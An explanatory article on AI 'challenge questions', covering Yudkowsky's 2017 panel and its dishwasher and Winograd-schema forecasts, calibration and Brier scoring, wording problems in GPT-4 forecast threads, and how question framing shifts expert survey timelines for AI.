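# Asking forecasters what AI will not be able to do soon: challenge questions, their wording and their record

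## The question put to an AI panel, and the terms needed to judge it

A challenge question asks someone to name a specific forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) that they hold with high confidence. It comes up in arguments about how soon AI will match people across the board, and it usually asks for the least impressive thing that AI will still be unable to do in about two years. The answer is a negative forecast, a claim that something will not happen by a stated date. The thing it names is a milestone, a specific feat by an AI system that somebody can check. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety, made this kind of question known in 2017. People have since put versions of it to sceptics, to forum readers before OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, and to both sides of the dispute over timelines,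 which are forecasts of when AI will reach some general level, such as matching humans at most work.

Asking about the near future is attractive mostly because the answers can be checked sooner. A claim made in 2017 about 2019 takes two years to check, whereas a claim that such AI was fifty years off could take decades. It is much less clear how much anyone can learn about the long-term claim from the short-term one.

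### The panel

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) mainly argues that no clear and agreed public sign will come before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the breadth of a human mind, and that people who wait for one before starting safety work will wait too long. Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom were agreeing that AGI was very far off, while two stayed quiet. In the question period, he asked the panelists to be more concrete and name "the least impressive accomplishment that you are very confident cannot be done" within two years.

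After a silence, two panellists offered answers. He writes that they sounded more tentative than when they had claimed that AGI was decades away. One answer was "A robot puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them". The other concerned Winograd schemas, a test of language understanding. Recent results had been between 50 and 60%, and the panellist felt quite confident that nobody would get "80, 90%" in the next two years, whatever techniques people used.

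Yudkowsky cared more about the silence than about the two answers. He thought the panellists first tried to consult a mental model of progress in their field during that silence, and he concluded that their confidence about the distant future had not come from one. He argued that anyone who can say what will be impossible in ten years should readily be able to make weaker claims about the next two.

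All of this is the questioner's own account, written to support an argument. He names neither the conference nor the two people who answered, though he mentions that Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, was present. The panel's date matters because the two-year forecast runs from it. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) lists the essay as a new post, and Yudkowsky wrote then that the Winograd forecast had about one year left, which puts the panel around the turn of 2016 to 2017.

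A conference on beneficial AI fits those details. It was held at Asilomar in California from 3 to 8 January 2017, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. The programme in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists a session on the morning of 7 January about whether, when and how people will create human-level AI, with Hassabis among its eight panellists. Yudkowsky sat on a different panel two days earlier and appears in the group photograph. The programme also lists a panel on 4 January titled "Will we ever build human-level AI?", but it had only four members, and if two of them stayed quiet it is hard to say that "most" were agreeing. The 7 January session therefore looks like the better match, but this is an inference, because the programme does not record questions from the floor and "was present" is a slightly odd way to describe a panellist. If the inference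 is right, the two years ended in early January 2019.

### What a Winograd schema is

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, built so that changing one word changes what the pronoun refers to. Mind Matters (2020) gives the original example, from the AI pioneer Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" refers to the councilmen, but if "feared" is replaced with "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader has to rely on knowledge of councils, protests and why an official might refuse a permit. For this reason, researchers treated the schemas as a test of common sense.

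The scores need some care, because each schema offers only two candidates and a coin gets half of them right. Suppose a system really works out a share *k* of the schemas and guesses on the rest. Its score will be about

*k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = (1 + *k*)/2.

A score of 60% then corresponds to working out 20% of the schemas, 80% to working out 60%, and 90% to working out 80%. Real systems do not divide so neatly into knowing and guessing, but the formula gives a fairer idea of how much improvement the panellist was ruling out. It was a rise from working out almost none of the schemas to working out well over half. In the essay, Yudkowsky reports a system that had reached about 70%, or *k* = 40%, so the forecast had not yet failed when he published.

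### Probability as a commitment, and calibration

"Quite confident" is hard to hold anybody to. A number is easier. Someone who gives 95% to the claim "no robot will put away the dishes by January 2019" has committed to a confidence level, the probability that a forecaster gives to their own claim being right, and one can translate it into a bet. At 95% a person should be indifferent to risking $19 in order to win $1, since the average gain is 0.95 × $1 and the average loss is 0.05 × $19, and both come to 95 cents. Someone who would refuse that bet at any stake, however small, probably does not believe the 95%. (Large stakes muddy this, because people dislike the chance of a large loss for reasons that have nothing to do with robots.)

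A forecaster who states 95% still allows a 5% chance that the robot will put away the dishes, so a single outcome is hard to interpret. Readers can check calibration over many claims, which is the match between the stated probabilities and how often the claims come true. Of twenty claims made at 95%, about nineteen should hold.

A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes twenty independent claims at 95% has only a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing all twenty hold, so most such batches will contain at least one failure. The panel produced only two claims, which are too few to reveal much about its calibration. If one forecaster's "95%" claims hold 95% of the time and another's hold only 80% of the time, the first will get two out of two with probability 0.90 and the second with probability 0.64. Seeing both claims hold should therefore raise the odds in favour of the first forecaster by a factor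 of only 1.4. A failure would be stronger evidence, because the second forecaster is four times as likely as the first to fail on any one claim.

Telling apart forecasters whose accuracy is closer takes far more data. Over 100 independent claims, a forecaster who is right 95% of the time should expect five failures, give or take two, and one who is right 90% of the time should expect ten, give or take three, so even then their records can overlap. Few people have made 100 public negative forecasts about AI, and forecasts in one field are rarely independent, because a single advance in language models can overturn a dozen claims in the same month.

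A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing much. Someone who gives 50% to heads on every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but has no skill. Similarly, someone could build a spotless record at 99% by forecasting that no AI will win an Olympic marathon this year or next. Judging a forecaster therefore requires looking at how hard the claims were as well as how many proved true.

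### Credible intervals

When a forecast concerns a quantity, such as next year's best score on a test, the forecaster can give a credible interval, which is a range that they believe contains the true value with a stated probability. For example, in June 2018 a user, Anthony (2018), opened the question *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI challenge* on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast questions with closing dates. The combined forecast of 77 people had a median of 88.7%, with a quarter of the probability below 81.7% and a quarter above 93.0%. The range from 81.7% to 93.0% is therefore a 50% credible interval. If the group were calibrated, such intervals would contain the true value half the time. A 90% interval from the same people would be wider.

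A forecaster answering a challenge question in effect gives the upper end of an interval, and one who is very unsure about progress will have to put it high. For example, a panellist in January 2017 might have had a 90% interval of 58% to 78% for the best Winograd score two years later, with the remaining probability split equally between the two sides. Only 5% would lie above 78%, so that panellist could say with 95% confidence that nobody would reach 80%. A colleague with the same middle guess but an interval of 44% to 92% could not say so, and would have to pick a mark above 92% to be equally confident. Yudkowsky credited most of the panel with realising that two years of research papers called for wide intervals with generous upper bounds.

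A single miss does not discredit a 90% interval. About one outcome in ten should fall outside such intervals, so a long list of forecasts should include some misses. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at a 2016 survey of 352 experts and finds one case in which events fell outside their 90% intervals. The experts had been 90% sure that AI would by then have beaten humans at the video game Angry Birds, and it had not.

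### Horizons and resolution criteria

The horizon is the period that a forecast covers, and the probability means nothing without it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that a milestone is reached within two years, and assume for simplicity that the chance stays the same in each later two-year period until it is reached. The chance that it is reached within ten years is then 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The forecaster can therefore be very confident that the milestone won't be reached within two years but only moderately confident that it won't be reached within ten. In practice the rate may not be constant, since money, attention or a new method could raise it and a dead end could lower it.

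Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether a predicted event happened, and the panel's two answers had none. The dishwasher answer leaves unclear whether a robot must work in a stranger's house or need only do the job once in a laboratory kitchen that its builders arranged. It also sets no time limit and doesn't specify whether chipping one plate while putting away forty counts as breaking the dishes. The Winograd answer contains figures, but "80, 90%" leaves unclear whether a score of 85% would count, and the answer doesn't specify which collection of schemas the system must be tested on. These gaps would not matter if the results were far from the threshold, but a forecaster cannot know in advance that they will be.

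Even carefully written questions can be hard to resolve. In December 2016, a few weeks before the Asilomar conference, Metaculus opened *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (2016), a question on whether the coming Winograd competition would bring significant progress. Seventy-two forecasters put the chance at 33%. In June 2018 the site resolved the question as "Ambiguous", neither yes nor no. It resolved the later question, the one with the median of 88.7%, the same way. As a result, well over a hundred forecasts on the panellist's chosen subject cannot be used to judge anyone's accuracy.

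### The Brier score

Where a question does resolve, a scoring rule turns the stated probability and the outcome into a penalty or a reward. The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the simplest one in common use. Write *p* for the probability given to a claim, and let *o* be 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. The penalty is

(*p* − *o*)².

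Lower is better. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who says 50% pays 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's original formula adds up the errors on both outcomes, which doubles all of these figures.)

A claim made at 95% incurs a penalty of (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 if it holds and (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025, or 361 times as much, if it fails. A calibrated forecaster's 95% claims fail one time in twenty, so the average penalty is 0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.9025 = 0.0475. If a forecaster's 95% claims hold only 80% of the time, the average penalty is 0.8 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.9025 = 0.1825. Saying 80% instead would reduce that average to 0.16. In general, forecasters minimize their expected penalty under the Brier rule by giving the probability they really believe.

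In Metaculus' *By May 2020, will a single language model obtain an average score* (2019), 74 forecasters gave an 85% chance that one model would average at least 90% on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. This did not happen, so the penalty on their forecast was 0.7225, nearly three times the penalty for a 50% forecast. These forecasters expected too much progress, but the rule penalises equally confident forecasts of too little progress by the same amount.

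Neither panellist gave a number in Yudkowsky's account, so anyone scoring them has to assume one. If "very confident" meant 95% for both, the average penalty would be 0.0025 if both claims held and 0.4525 if one of them failed. The second score is worse than the 0.25 a person would get by answering 50% to everything.

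## What each part of the wording asks for

Yudkowsky's question sounds casual, but it sets a small optimization problem. Write *F* for the set of feats that a forecaster might name, *T* for the deadline and *c* for the confidence level that counts as "very confident". The feats that are safe enough to name form the set

*A* = {*x* in *F* : P(nobody does *x* by *T*) ≥ *c*}.

The answer is the member of *A* that ranks lowest in impressiveness.

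Naming some member of *A* is easy. A panellist who thinks AGI is decades away could safely answer "AGI", but that answer would be useless. Finding the lowest member is much harder, because the forecaster has to compare feats near the edge of what seems possible.

Suppose a forecaster in January 2017 considers four feats for a robot, listed here from least to most impressive. The two-year figures are invented. Each ten-year figure is the fifth power of the two-year figure beside it, assuming, as before, that the chance stays the same in every two-year period.

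| Feat | Chance that no robot does it within two years | Chance that no robot does it within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Wipes a table in a laboratory | 60% | 8% |
| Unloads a dishwasher in a home that is new to it | 91% | 62% |
| Cooks dinner in a home that is new to it | 97% | 86% |
| Runs a household alone for a week | 99.5% | 98% |

The forecaster's answer depends on the time horizon and on what "very confident" means, even though her opinion of robots stays the same. Over two years, she would name the dishwasher if it means 90%, dinner if it means 95%, and the household if it means 99%. Over ten years, she would name the household at 90% and nothing on the list at 99%.

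Raising *c* or moving *T* later can only remove feats from *A*, so the answer either stays the same or becomes more impressive. This supports part of Yudkowsky's argument. If nobody does a feat in ten years, nobody does it in the first two, so anyone who can name a feat for ten years also has an answer for two years that is no more impressive.

A feat's difficulty can also vary in small steps. For example, the robot might have one, two or three hours to do the dishes. A forecaster who searches thoroughly will keep making the feat easier until the probability that AI can't do it falls to about *c*. An ideal answer at 90% therefore has about a 10% chance of being wrong.

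### "Least impressive"

The wording doesn't say what makes a feat impressive, or to whom. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who replied to Yudkowsky's essay in October 2017, wrote that impressiveness could mean how hard a task currently seems, whether the public or other researchers would find it cool, whether it would be impressive for a child, or some mixture of these. He presumed that Yudkowsky meant perceived difficulty, but thought people could easily misread the wording, some of them on purpose.

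How difficult a task is depends on whether a person or a machine is doing it. IEEE Spectrum's *Humanoid Robot Olympics* grades household jobs by how hard they are for a robot's hand. Using window cleaner and paper towels earns bronze, making a peanut butter sandwich earns silver, and gold requires picking the right key from a ring in the palm and turning it in a lock without putting the keys down. Most adults would find these about equally easy. So the dishwasher answer can sound very timid to someone who ranks tasks by human effort, but fairly bold to a roboticist.

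In August 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong asked readers *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do*. One answer was to learn an unfamiliar board game about as complex as chess from a written explanation and play it as well as a human beginner. Another reader objected that this would be "insanely impressive" and said they would expect a model that could do it to be AGI. Others proposed telling today's date and brushing someone's teeth. A text model has no clock or arms, so we learn almost nothing about its intelligence from these forecasts. Whoever asks the question has to restrict *F* to feats that the system could at least attempt.

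Impressiveness also has to differ from surprise, or the question becomes trivial. One common measure of surprise is −log₂ of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If somebody achieves a feat that was given a 10% chance, the surprise is 3.3 bits, and at a 1% chance it is 6.6 bits. On this scale, the feats a forecaster is most confident won't happen are automatically the most surprising, and the "least surprising" feat that is safe to name is any feat with probability *c*. A reader in the 2022 thread pointed out this trade-off between certainty and surprise.

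A companion post, *What's the Most Impressive Thing That GPT-4 Could Plausibly Do?*, distinguishes "impressive" from "surprising". It explains "impressive" as economically useful, at least as good as human experts, or startlingly creative. Reversing a long text would be surprising for GPT-4 but not impressive by that standard.

### "Very confident"

Mowshowitz observes that people sometimes use "very confident" for 90% or less and sometimes for 99% or more. Someone answering in public has to decide what probability the questioner meant, what probability the audience will take the words to mean, and what probability the audience thinks the questioner meant, and these may all differ.

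Yudkowsky asked the panel for something they were "very confident" about, but in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* he describes them as working out which experiences their model of the field "definitely prohibited". Read literally, "definitely prohibited" sets *c* at 100%, and hardly any feat of engineering can be ruled out with that much confidence. Confidence in the answers about GPT-4 ranged from just above 50% to above 99%, so some of them would not count as very confident on any reading.

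Betting odds can remove the ambiguity, but only if people say which number is the stake. In an earlier thread, *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?*, a participant asked for a claim that someone held with less than 80% confidence but would still bet $100 on at 2:1. This seems to mean risking $100 to win $50, which makes sense if the claim is more than 67% likely. The thread also includes a request for something a person would bet on at 2:1 "but not 1:1". Here 2:1 must mean risking $100 to win $200, since otherwise 1:1 would be the better deal, and the bet makes sense if the claim is more than 33% likely.

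### "Cannot be done"

People can observe that nobody has performed a feat, but this doesn't show that it can't be done, since it may be that nobody cared to try. In a later forum discussion about dish-handling robots, one commenter imagined a world in which the top experts could program such a robot in a weekend but were busy with other things. The forecast would then come true even though the belief behind it was wrong.

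Naming a feat in public can also make it more likely to happen. Yudkowsky remarks that the panellists knew Hassabis might have DeepMind do whatever they named. Mowshowitz calls this the Hassabis effect and says an honest answerer must allow for it. The relevant probability is then P(nobody does *x* by *T*, given that I name *x* now), which may be lower than the one the forecaster had in mind before speaking.

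The panel's question also covered every method, and the panellist who chose Winograd schemas accepted this. That is a large concession, because some methods involve no intelligence. The same commenter described a dish machine that was too big for a kitchen, almost entirely dumb and full of foam padding, and compared it to cranberry harvesting. Farmers flood the field, knock the berries loose and skim them off the water, so no robot arm has to find individual berries. A machine like that could put away dishes without breaking them, but we would learn little about AI from it.

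Asking about one named model avoids most of this but creates other problems. A language model's performance depends on its prompt, the text a user gives it, so "GPT-4 cannot do *x*" means that no prompt will get it to do *x*. Failed prompts cannot prove that claim, however many there are, because a single untried prompt could still refute it. When *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?* referred to "the right prompt", a reader asked how anyone would know they had used the right one.

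It also matters what counts as part of the model. Two people in the 2022 thread forecast failures at multiplying five-digit numbers and at reversing strings of text. Both said the forecast would be plainly wrong if GPT-4 could write and run a computer program, and the second also made an exception for special training on the task. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *What to expect when you’re expecting*, put such limits into the forecasts themselves. He predicted that GPT-5 "by itself" would not be AGI, and that "without external aids" it would not beat Cicero, Meta's system, at the board game Diplomacy. These restrictions make a forecast less likely to be wrong, but also less relevant to what people will be able to do with AI, since in practice they will use whatever aids they have.

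A model can also succeed on some attempts and fail on others. One participant in *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?* suggested asking the model the same physics question 1,000 times and counting it as able if it was right more than 95% of the time. With a true success rate near 95%, the standard error would be about 0.7 percentage points, so only a model very close to the threshold would be in doubt. A numerical threshold can still leave other words ambiguous. The same thread contains a claim about GPT-4 beating "a random go bot" in 99% of 1,000 games. The person who made the claim meant a program that plays random moves. Another reader took it to mean an ordinary program picked from a Go server, and was about 95% sure that GPT-4 would not beat an average one even half the time.

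### "In the next two years"

The deadline of two years from the date of the question is clear enough, although some of the relevant progress may already exist in private. The paper that Yudkowsky cites for the 70% Winograd result must have been submitted no later than 44 days after the conference, and much of the work was probably done by the time the panel met. A forecaster on a stage is therefore predicting two years of publications, and other people have already seen the work that will appear in the first few months.

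When a question names a future model, the deadline is that model's release, and nobody outside the company knows when that will be or exactly what the company will release. One participant in *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?* defined GPT-4 as a model released on OpenAI's website before the end of 2022, with "GPT" in its name and at least ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-3. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, too late to meet that definition, and did not publish its size.

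Readers answering the 2022 question were instead supposed to state their assumptions, by predicting that a GPT-4 of a certain kind and size can't do a certain thing. This makes the uncertainty clear, but the forecast is void if an assumption turns out false, and it never resolves if nobody can check the assumption. The person who named the board game avoided these problems by making a claim about whatever OpenAI called GPT-4, or about GPT-3's clear successor, regardless of size, provided that it appeared within two years.

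### Finding an answer on the spot

Mowshowitz asks what the panel's question demands of somebody who does have a detailed model of AI progress. Such a person must first decide what "very confident" and "impressive" mean here. Next comes a search for unimpressive things that seem safe to rule out for two years, with an adjustment for the Hassabis effect. The answerer then has to find the least impressive of them and, last of all, decide whether to say it aloud. (That final decision turns largely on reputation.)

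Mowshowitz mainly argues that looking up a probability is different from finding a minimum. Someone with a perfect model who is asked "What's the chance that machine learning can put away the dishes within two years?" can do some arithmetic and reply "3.74%". The panel's question doesn't specify a feat, so the answerer has to generate candidates and do the arithmetic for each one. Fifty candidates at ten seconds apiece would take more than eight minutes. Yudkowsky thought that people who were confident about the next ten years should have had two-year predictions "queued up and ready to go". Mowshowitz replies that people would have this particular answer ready only if they expected someone to ask for it, and that questions about the least impressive member of any class are rare.

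Mowshowitz seems right that a pause by itself reveals little. Panellists with good models would need time to search for an answer, and those without models would have nothing to search with, so both would pause. Yudkowsky could answer that nobody on the stage needed the exact minimum, and that someone who thinks regularly about the limits of current methods should be able to offer a rough answer fairly quickly, even if they think of a better one later. On that view, a very long silence would be some evidence that the panellists lacked models, but Yudkowsky doesn't say in his account how long this one lasted, and two people did answer. Mowshowitz agrees with him that most public talk about distant AI does not rest on models of progress, but doesn't think this silence shows it.

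### Other versions of the question

| Version | What the answerer must name | Confidence | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panel, about 2017 | Least impressive feat that nobody can do | "Very confident" | Two years |
| *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?* | Any feat beyond the model | Left open | The model's release |
| *What’s the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won’t be Able to Do*, 2022 | Least impressive feat beyond the model | Left open | The model's release |
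| *What’s the Most Impressive Thing That GPT-4 Could Plausibly Do?*, 2022 | Most impressive feat within the model's reach | About 5% that it can | The model's release |
| A forum question, about 2025 | Easiest thing that large language models (LLMs) won't be able to do | Left open | End of 2026 and end of 2030 |
| Interviews with AI researchers, 2011 | Milestone that would put human-level AI within five years | Left open | None |

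If the question omits "least impressive", as the earlier GPT-4 thread did, any member of *A* is a valid answer. People could name feats as impressive as playing Go better than DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program that had learned from millions of games. That is a reasonable forecast, but readers learn little from it about where the forecaster thinks the limit of AI's abilities will be.

The mirror question asks for the most impressive *x* for which P(GPT-4 can do *x*) is about 5%. It tells people to make the task more impressive if the probability is too high and less impressive if it is too low. One reader did this in public. He first gave at least a 50% chance that GPT-4 could teach new skills to people who learn on their own and know the basics of prompting. He then raised the task to tutoring most undergraduate subjects at a middling professional standard, which he put at more like 10 to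 20%, and reached 5% only by adding useful brainstorming on graduate-level research. The panel's question involves the same adjustment, but panelists don't make it in public.

A forecaster who gives the model a 5% chance of achieving a feat is 95% confident that it can't, so the mirror question and the original at 95% are about the same boundary. But the original leads people to look for modest tasks on which the model is oddly weak, while the mirror leads them to look for impressive ones on which it might be oddly strong. Asking one person both questions would show how wide a range of feats they are unsure about.

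The question about LLMs covers a whole technology rather than one company's model, and it uses calendar dates. The two dates also allow a consistency check, because anything LLMs still can't do at the end of 2030 must also be beyond them at the end of 2026, unless they lose abilities in between. The respondent expected LLMs in 2030 still to often get simple geometric word problems wrong when the problems involved an unusual object with several parts. He was not sure that his examples were strictly the easiest. He had chosen tasks on which he expected LLMs to fall far short of the impression they give, rather than ranking tasks by ease or impressiveness. He also warned that developers could use non-LLM modules to patch any example that became famous enough, which again raises the problem of where the system ends.

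The 2011 version is less similar to the challenge question. In the comments under *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a reader suggested that surveys ask researchers what their personal fire alarm would be, or what they were confident would not be achieved in the next *N* years. Another replied that interviews from 2011 had included a similar question. Alexander Kruel conducted these interviews, questioning 37 experts from 2011 onwards, according to *Kruel AI Interviews* by AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about the future of AI. He asked Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, for a milestone that would lead him to expect human-level machine intelligence "to be developed within five years thereafter". Legg thought it would be getting close when a machine could learn a really wide range of games from raw perceptual input and carry its understanding from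 one game to another.

Kruel's question therefore resembles the fire-alarm half of the reader's suggestion, not the negative forecast. It asks for an achievement that would make human-level AI highly probable within five years of it. A researcher can answer without any view on when that achievement will happen. It is unclear how many of the 37 were asked this question, because the later set of questions in LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* leaves it out.

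### The dishwasher answer, rewritten

"A robot puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them" needs at least a date, a setting, a success rate and a judge. A task from Katja Grace's (2016) list of AI tasks, cooperating with unfamiliar teammates in a video game such as Halo 5, shows how such details can be specified. The AI may use only the game's raw pixels, its audio and the team chat. Ways to judge it include online rankings and asking the human players afterwards whether it was a valuable teammate.

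In the same spirit, the panellist might have said:

> Before 7 January 2019, no robot that fits in an ordinary kitchen will put away ten loads of 40 mixed dishes without human help, taking under an hour a load and leaving at least 99% of the dishes unbroken and in the right cupboard. The loads will be spread over three homes that the robot's builders have never seen. Two roboticists with no tie to the builders will choose the homes and watch.

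The date is two years after the one the panel considered most likely. The size limit rules out the foam-padded machine, and the time limit rules out a robot that takes all night. The question requires unseen homes because builders can script a demonstration in a kitchen they know. In the forum discussion about dish-handling robots, a forecaster rejected a Boston Dynamics video as evidence because it showed a single cup going into a dishwasher and looked pre-programmed.

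The 99% replaces the phrase "without breaking them", which is stricter than it sounds. A robot that handles each dish safely 99% of the time has only a 67% chance of getting through a load of 40 without a breakage (0.99⁴⁰). To have the same chance over all ten loads, or 400 dishes, it would need to handle 99.9% of dishes safely. The judges also need to know what counts as help. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* counts any error that a human would have to fix as a failure, but its creator kept some discretion over the result.

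The original twelve words allow at least three readings. The loosest requires a robot to unload one dishwasher once, in a laboratory kitchen that its builders arranged. A forecaster in January 2017 might have given that a 60% chance by the deadline. The middle reading requires a robot to also manage a load in a home that is new to it. If she gave that a 15% chance given success in the laboratory, its overall chance is 0.60 × 0.15 = 9%. The strictest reading requires a robot to pass the full test above. If she gave that a 10% chance given success in the new home, its overall chance is 0.9%. Her confidence in the negative forecast is then 40%, 91% or 99.1%, depending on the reading. She shouldn't offer the forecast on the loosest reading. On the middle one it just passes as "very confident" at a 90% standard, and on the strictest it is so safe that she ought to look for a less impressive task.

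Those numbers are invented, but real forecasters also give very different probabilities to kitchen tasks with different conditions. Manifold's question on Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's "Coffee Test" asks whether a robot will enter an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen and make a cup of coffee before 2029. At one point traders gave that a 73% chance. Manifold's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* requires the AI to work in three unseen kitchens, cook at least twenty non-trivial dishes and fail no more than 1% of the time. Traders gave that 24%, even though the deadline was a year later. Both markets were small and cooking is harder than making coffee, so the stricter conditions account for only part of the gap.

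## How far wording has moved forecasts in surveys and experiments

Stricter conditions in a question about a kitchen robot change the event being forecast, so the forecasts should differ. Surveys of AI researchers have also found large differences between answers to differently worded questions about the same event, or about two events that should happen at nearly the same time. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts' survey of people who publish at leading AI conferences. Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that she led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

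### A fixed year or a fixed probability

Surveys can ask when AI will reach a milestone in two ways. A fixed-years question asks for the probability that AI will reach it within, say, 10, 20 or 40 years. A fixed-probabilities question asks how many years will pass before that probability is 10%, 50% and 90%. A person's answers to both should lie on the same curve of probability against time.

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) report on the 2016 survey, which 352 researchers answered (21% of those contacted). They put their questions about dates in two forms, which they describe as logically equivalent, but found that the choice of form affected the answers to all of these questions. They had no good reason to think either form more accurate, so they averaged the two.

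The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), was much larger. It covered 2,778 researchers, each randomly assigned to one form for the whole survey. The main milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The fixed-probabilities group's forecast reached a 50% chance after 17 years, and the fixed-years group's after 34 years. That 17-year difference is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast became earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which OpenAI released both ChatGPT and GPT-4.

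Those figures come from curves that the researchers fitted to each person's answers and then averaged. The effect also appears in the raw answers, so the fitting did not create it. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the raw answers separately for each form. The median fixed-probabilities respondent gave five years for a 10% chance and twenty years for a 50% chance. The median fixed-years respondent gave a 10% chance for ten years and a 50% chance for forty.

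These answers imply different negative forecasts, although respondents were assigned to the two groups at random. At least half of the fixed-years group were at least 90% sure that high-level machine intelligence would not arrive within ten years, so they could have made that claim in reply to a challenge question that required 90% confidence. At least half of the fixed-probabilities group thought the chance of its arrival would reach 10% within five years, so they could not have made the same claim for any period much longer than five years.

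The effect also appears for less remote milestones. For automation of the retail salesperson's job, the median respondent in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group put their 50% point in that year or earlier.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found much the same in a separate survey, run mostly in autumn 2019. They analysed forecasts from 296 machine learning researchers and estimated that, after allowing for demographic differences, fixed-probabilities questions produced timelines 57% shorter than fixed-years questions. On that estimate, a researcher whose answers to fixed-years questions implied a timeline of 40 years would give one of about 17 years if asked fixed-probabilities questions. No demographic characteristic was a statistically significant predictor in the same analysis.

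None of these surveys establishes why the effect occurs. One possibility is that a fixed-probabilities question presupposes that the milestone will arrive, since it asks for the year in which the chance reaches 90%. Someone who thinks it may never arrive has no obvious year to give. A fixed-years question lets that person answer 0%, which was the median answer in 2023 for the automation of all occupations within ten years.

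### A change of definition that made little difference

Zhang and colleagues also used an easier milestone. It required machines to outperform the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, whereas the 2016 AI Impacts survey required them to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The two forecasts were about equally distant, although an easier milestone should come sooner. The 2019 respondents gave theirs a 50% chance by 2060, 41 years away, and the 2016 respondents, analysed by the same method, gave the stricter one a 50% chance by 2058, 42 years away.

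Opinion may have shifted in the meantime and hidden the effect of the definition. Zhang and colleagues asked 49 people who had answered the stricter question in 2016 to answer it again, and their combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. If researchers as a whole had become that much more cautious, the easier definition did lead to earlier forecasts. But the shift among the 49 was not statistically significant, so people may instead have answered from a general sense of when "human-level AI" will come and paid little attention to the details of the definition.

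### Tasks or occupations

The largest effect comes from asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks". AI Impacts asks some respondents about high-level machine intelligence, which is defined by tasks, and others about "full automation of labor", which requires that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. It tells both groups to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. In 2023 it put the first question to 1,714 people and the second to 774.

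An occupation seems to consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or come close. The 2024 figures below come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the latest round of the survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The earlier figures come from the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025).

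| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all occupations | Gap in years | Occupations' wait divided by tasks' wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

The gap in years has narrowed since 2022 because both dates have moved closer. Measured from the year of each survey (last column), occupations are still about four times as far off as tasks, so the narrower gap is not good evidence that researchers are becoming more consistent.

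In 2023 the researchers also made an indirect estimate. They asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, and projected that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years from the direct question about tasks than to the 93 years from the one about occupations.

Most readers never see both the tasks date and the occupations date from the 2023 survey. Adamczewski looked at twenty articles that cite the survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the tasks date, and one gave both. He recommends pooling the answers into a single estimate, which by his method puts the 50% point at 2073. He acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion on this question undefined or unstable, and replies that combining partly different things is a normal part of science. Pooling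 produces a more balanced headline, but if few respondents would give 2073 in answer to any direct question, it is unclear whose opinion that date represents.

### Why the two answers differ

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. According to Portfolio, the report on the 2024 round doesn't settle the question either. The 2024 preprint offers several possible causes.

One possible explanation for the gap is a difference in the instructions. Only the tasks question includes the instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so people answering about occupations may have allowed for wars or economic collapse. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In 2023 the tasks forecast reached 50% in 2047, while the occupations forecast, calculated the same way, didn't reach 20% until 2051. If the two groups otherwise agreed, the second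 must have thought it at least 60% likely that a disruption would still be holding AI back in 2047 (0.4 × 50% = 20%), and few machine learning researchers are likely to be that pessimistic.

Respondents may also have pictured physical work when thinking of occupations but not when thinking of tasks or, despite the instruction, taken "automatable" to mean that employers had actually switched to machines. Grace and colleagues say that both seem possible, based on their experience of testing the questions.

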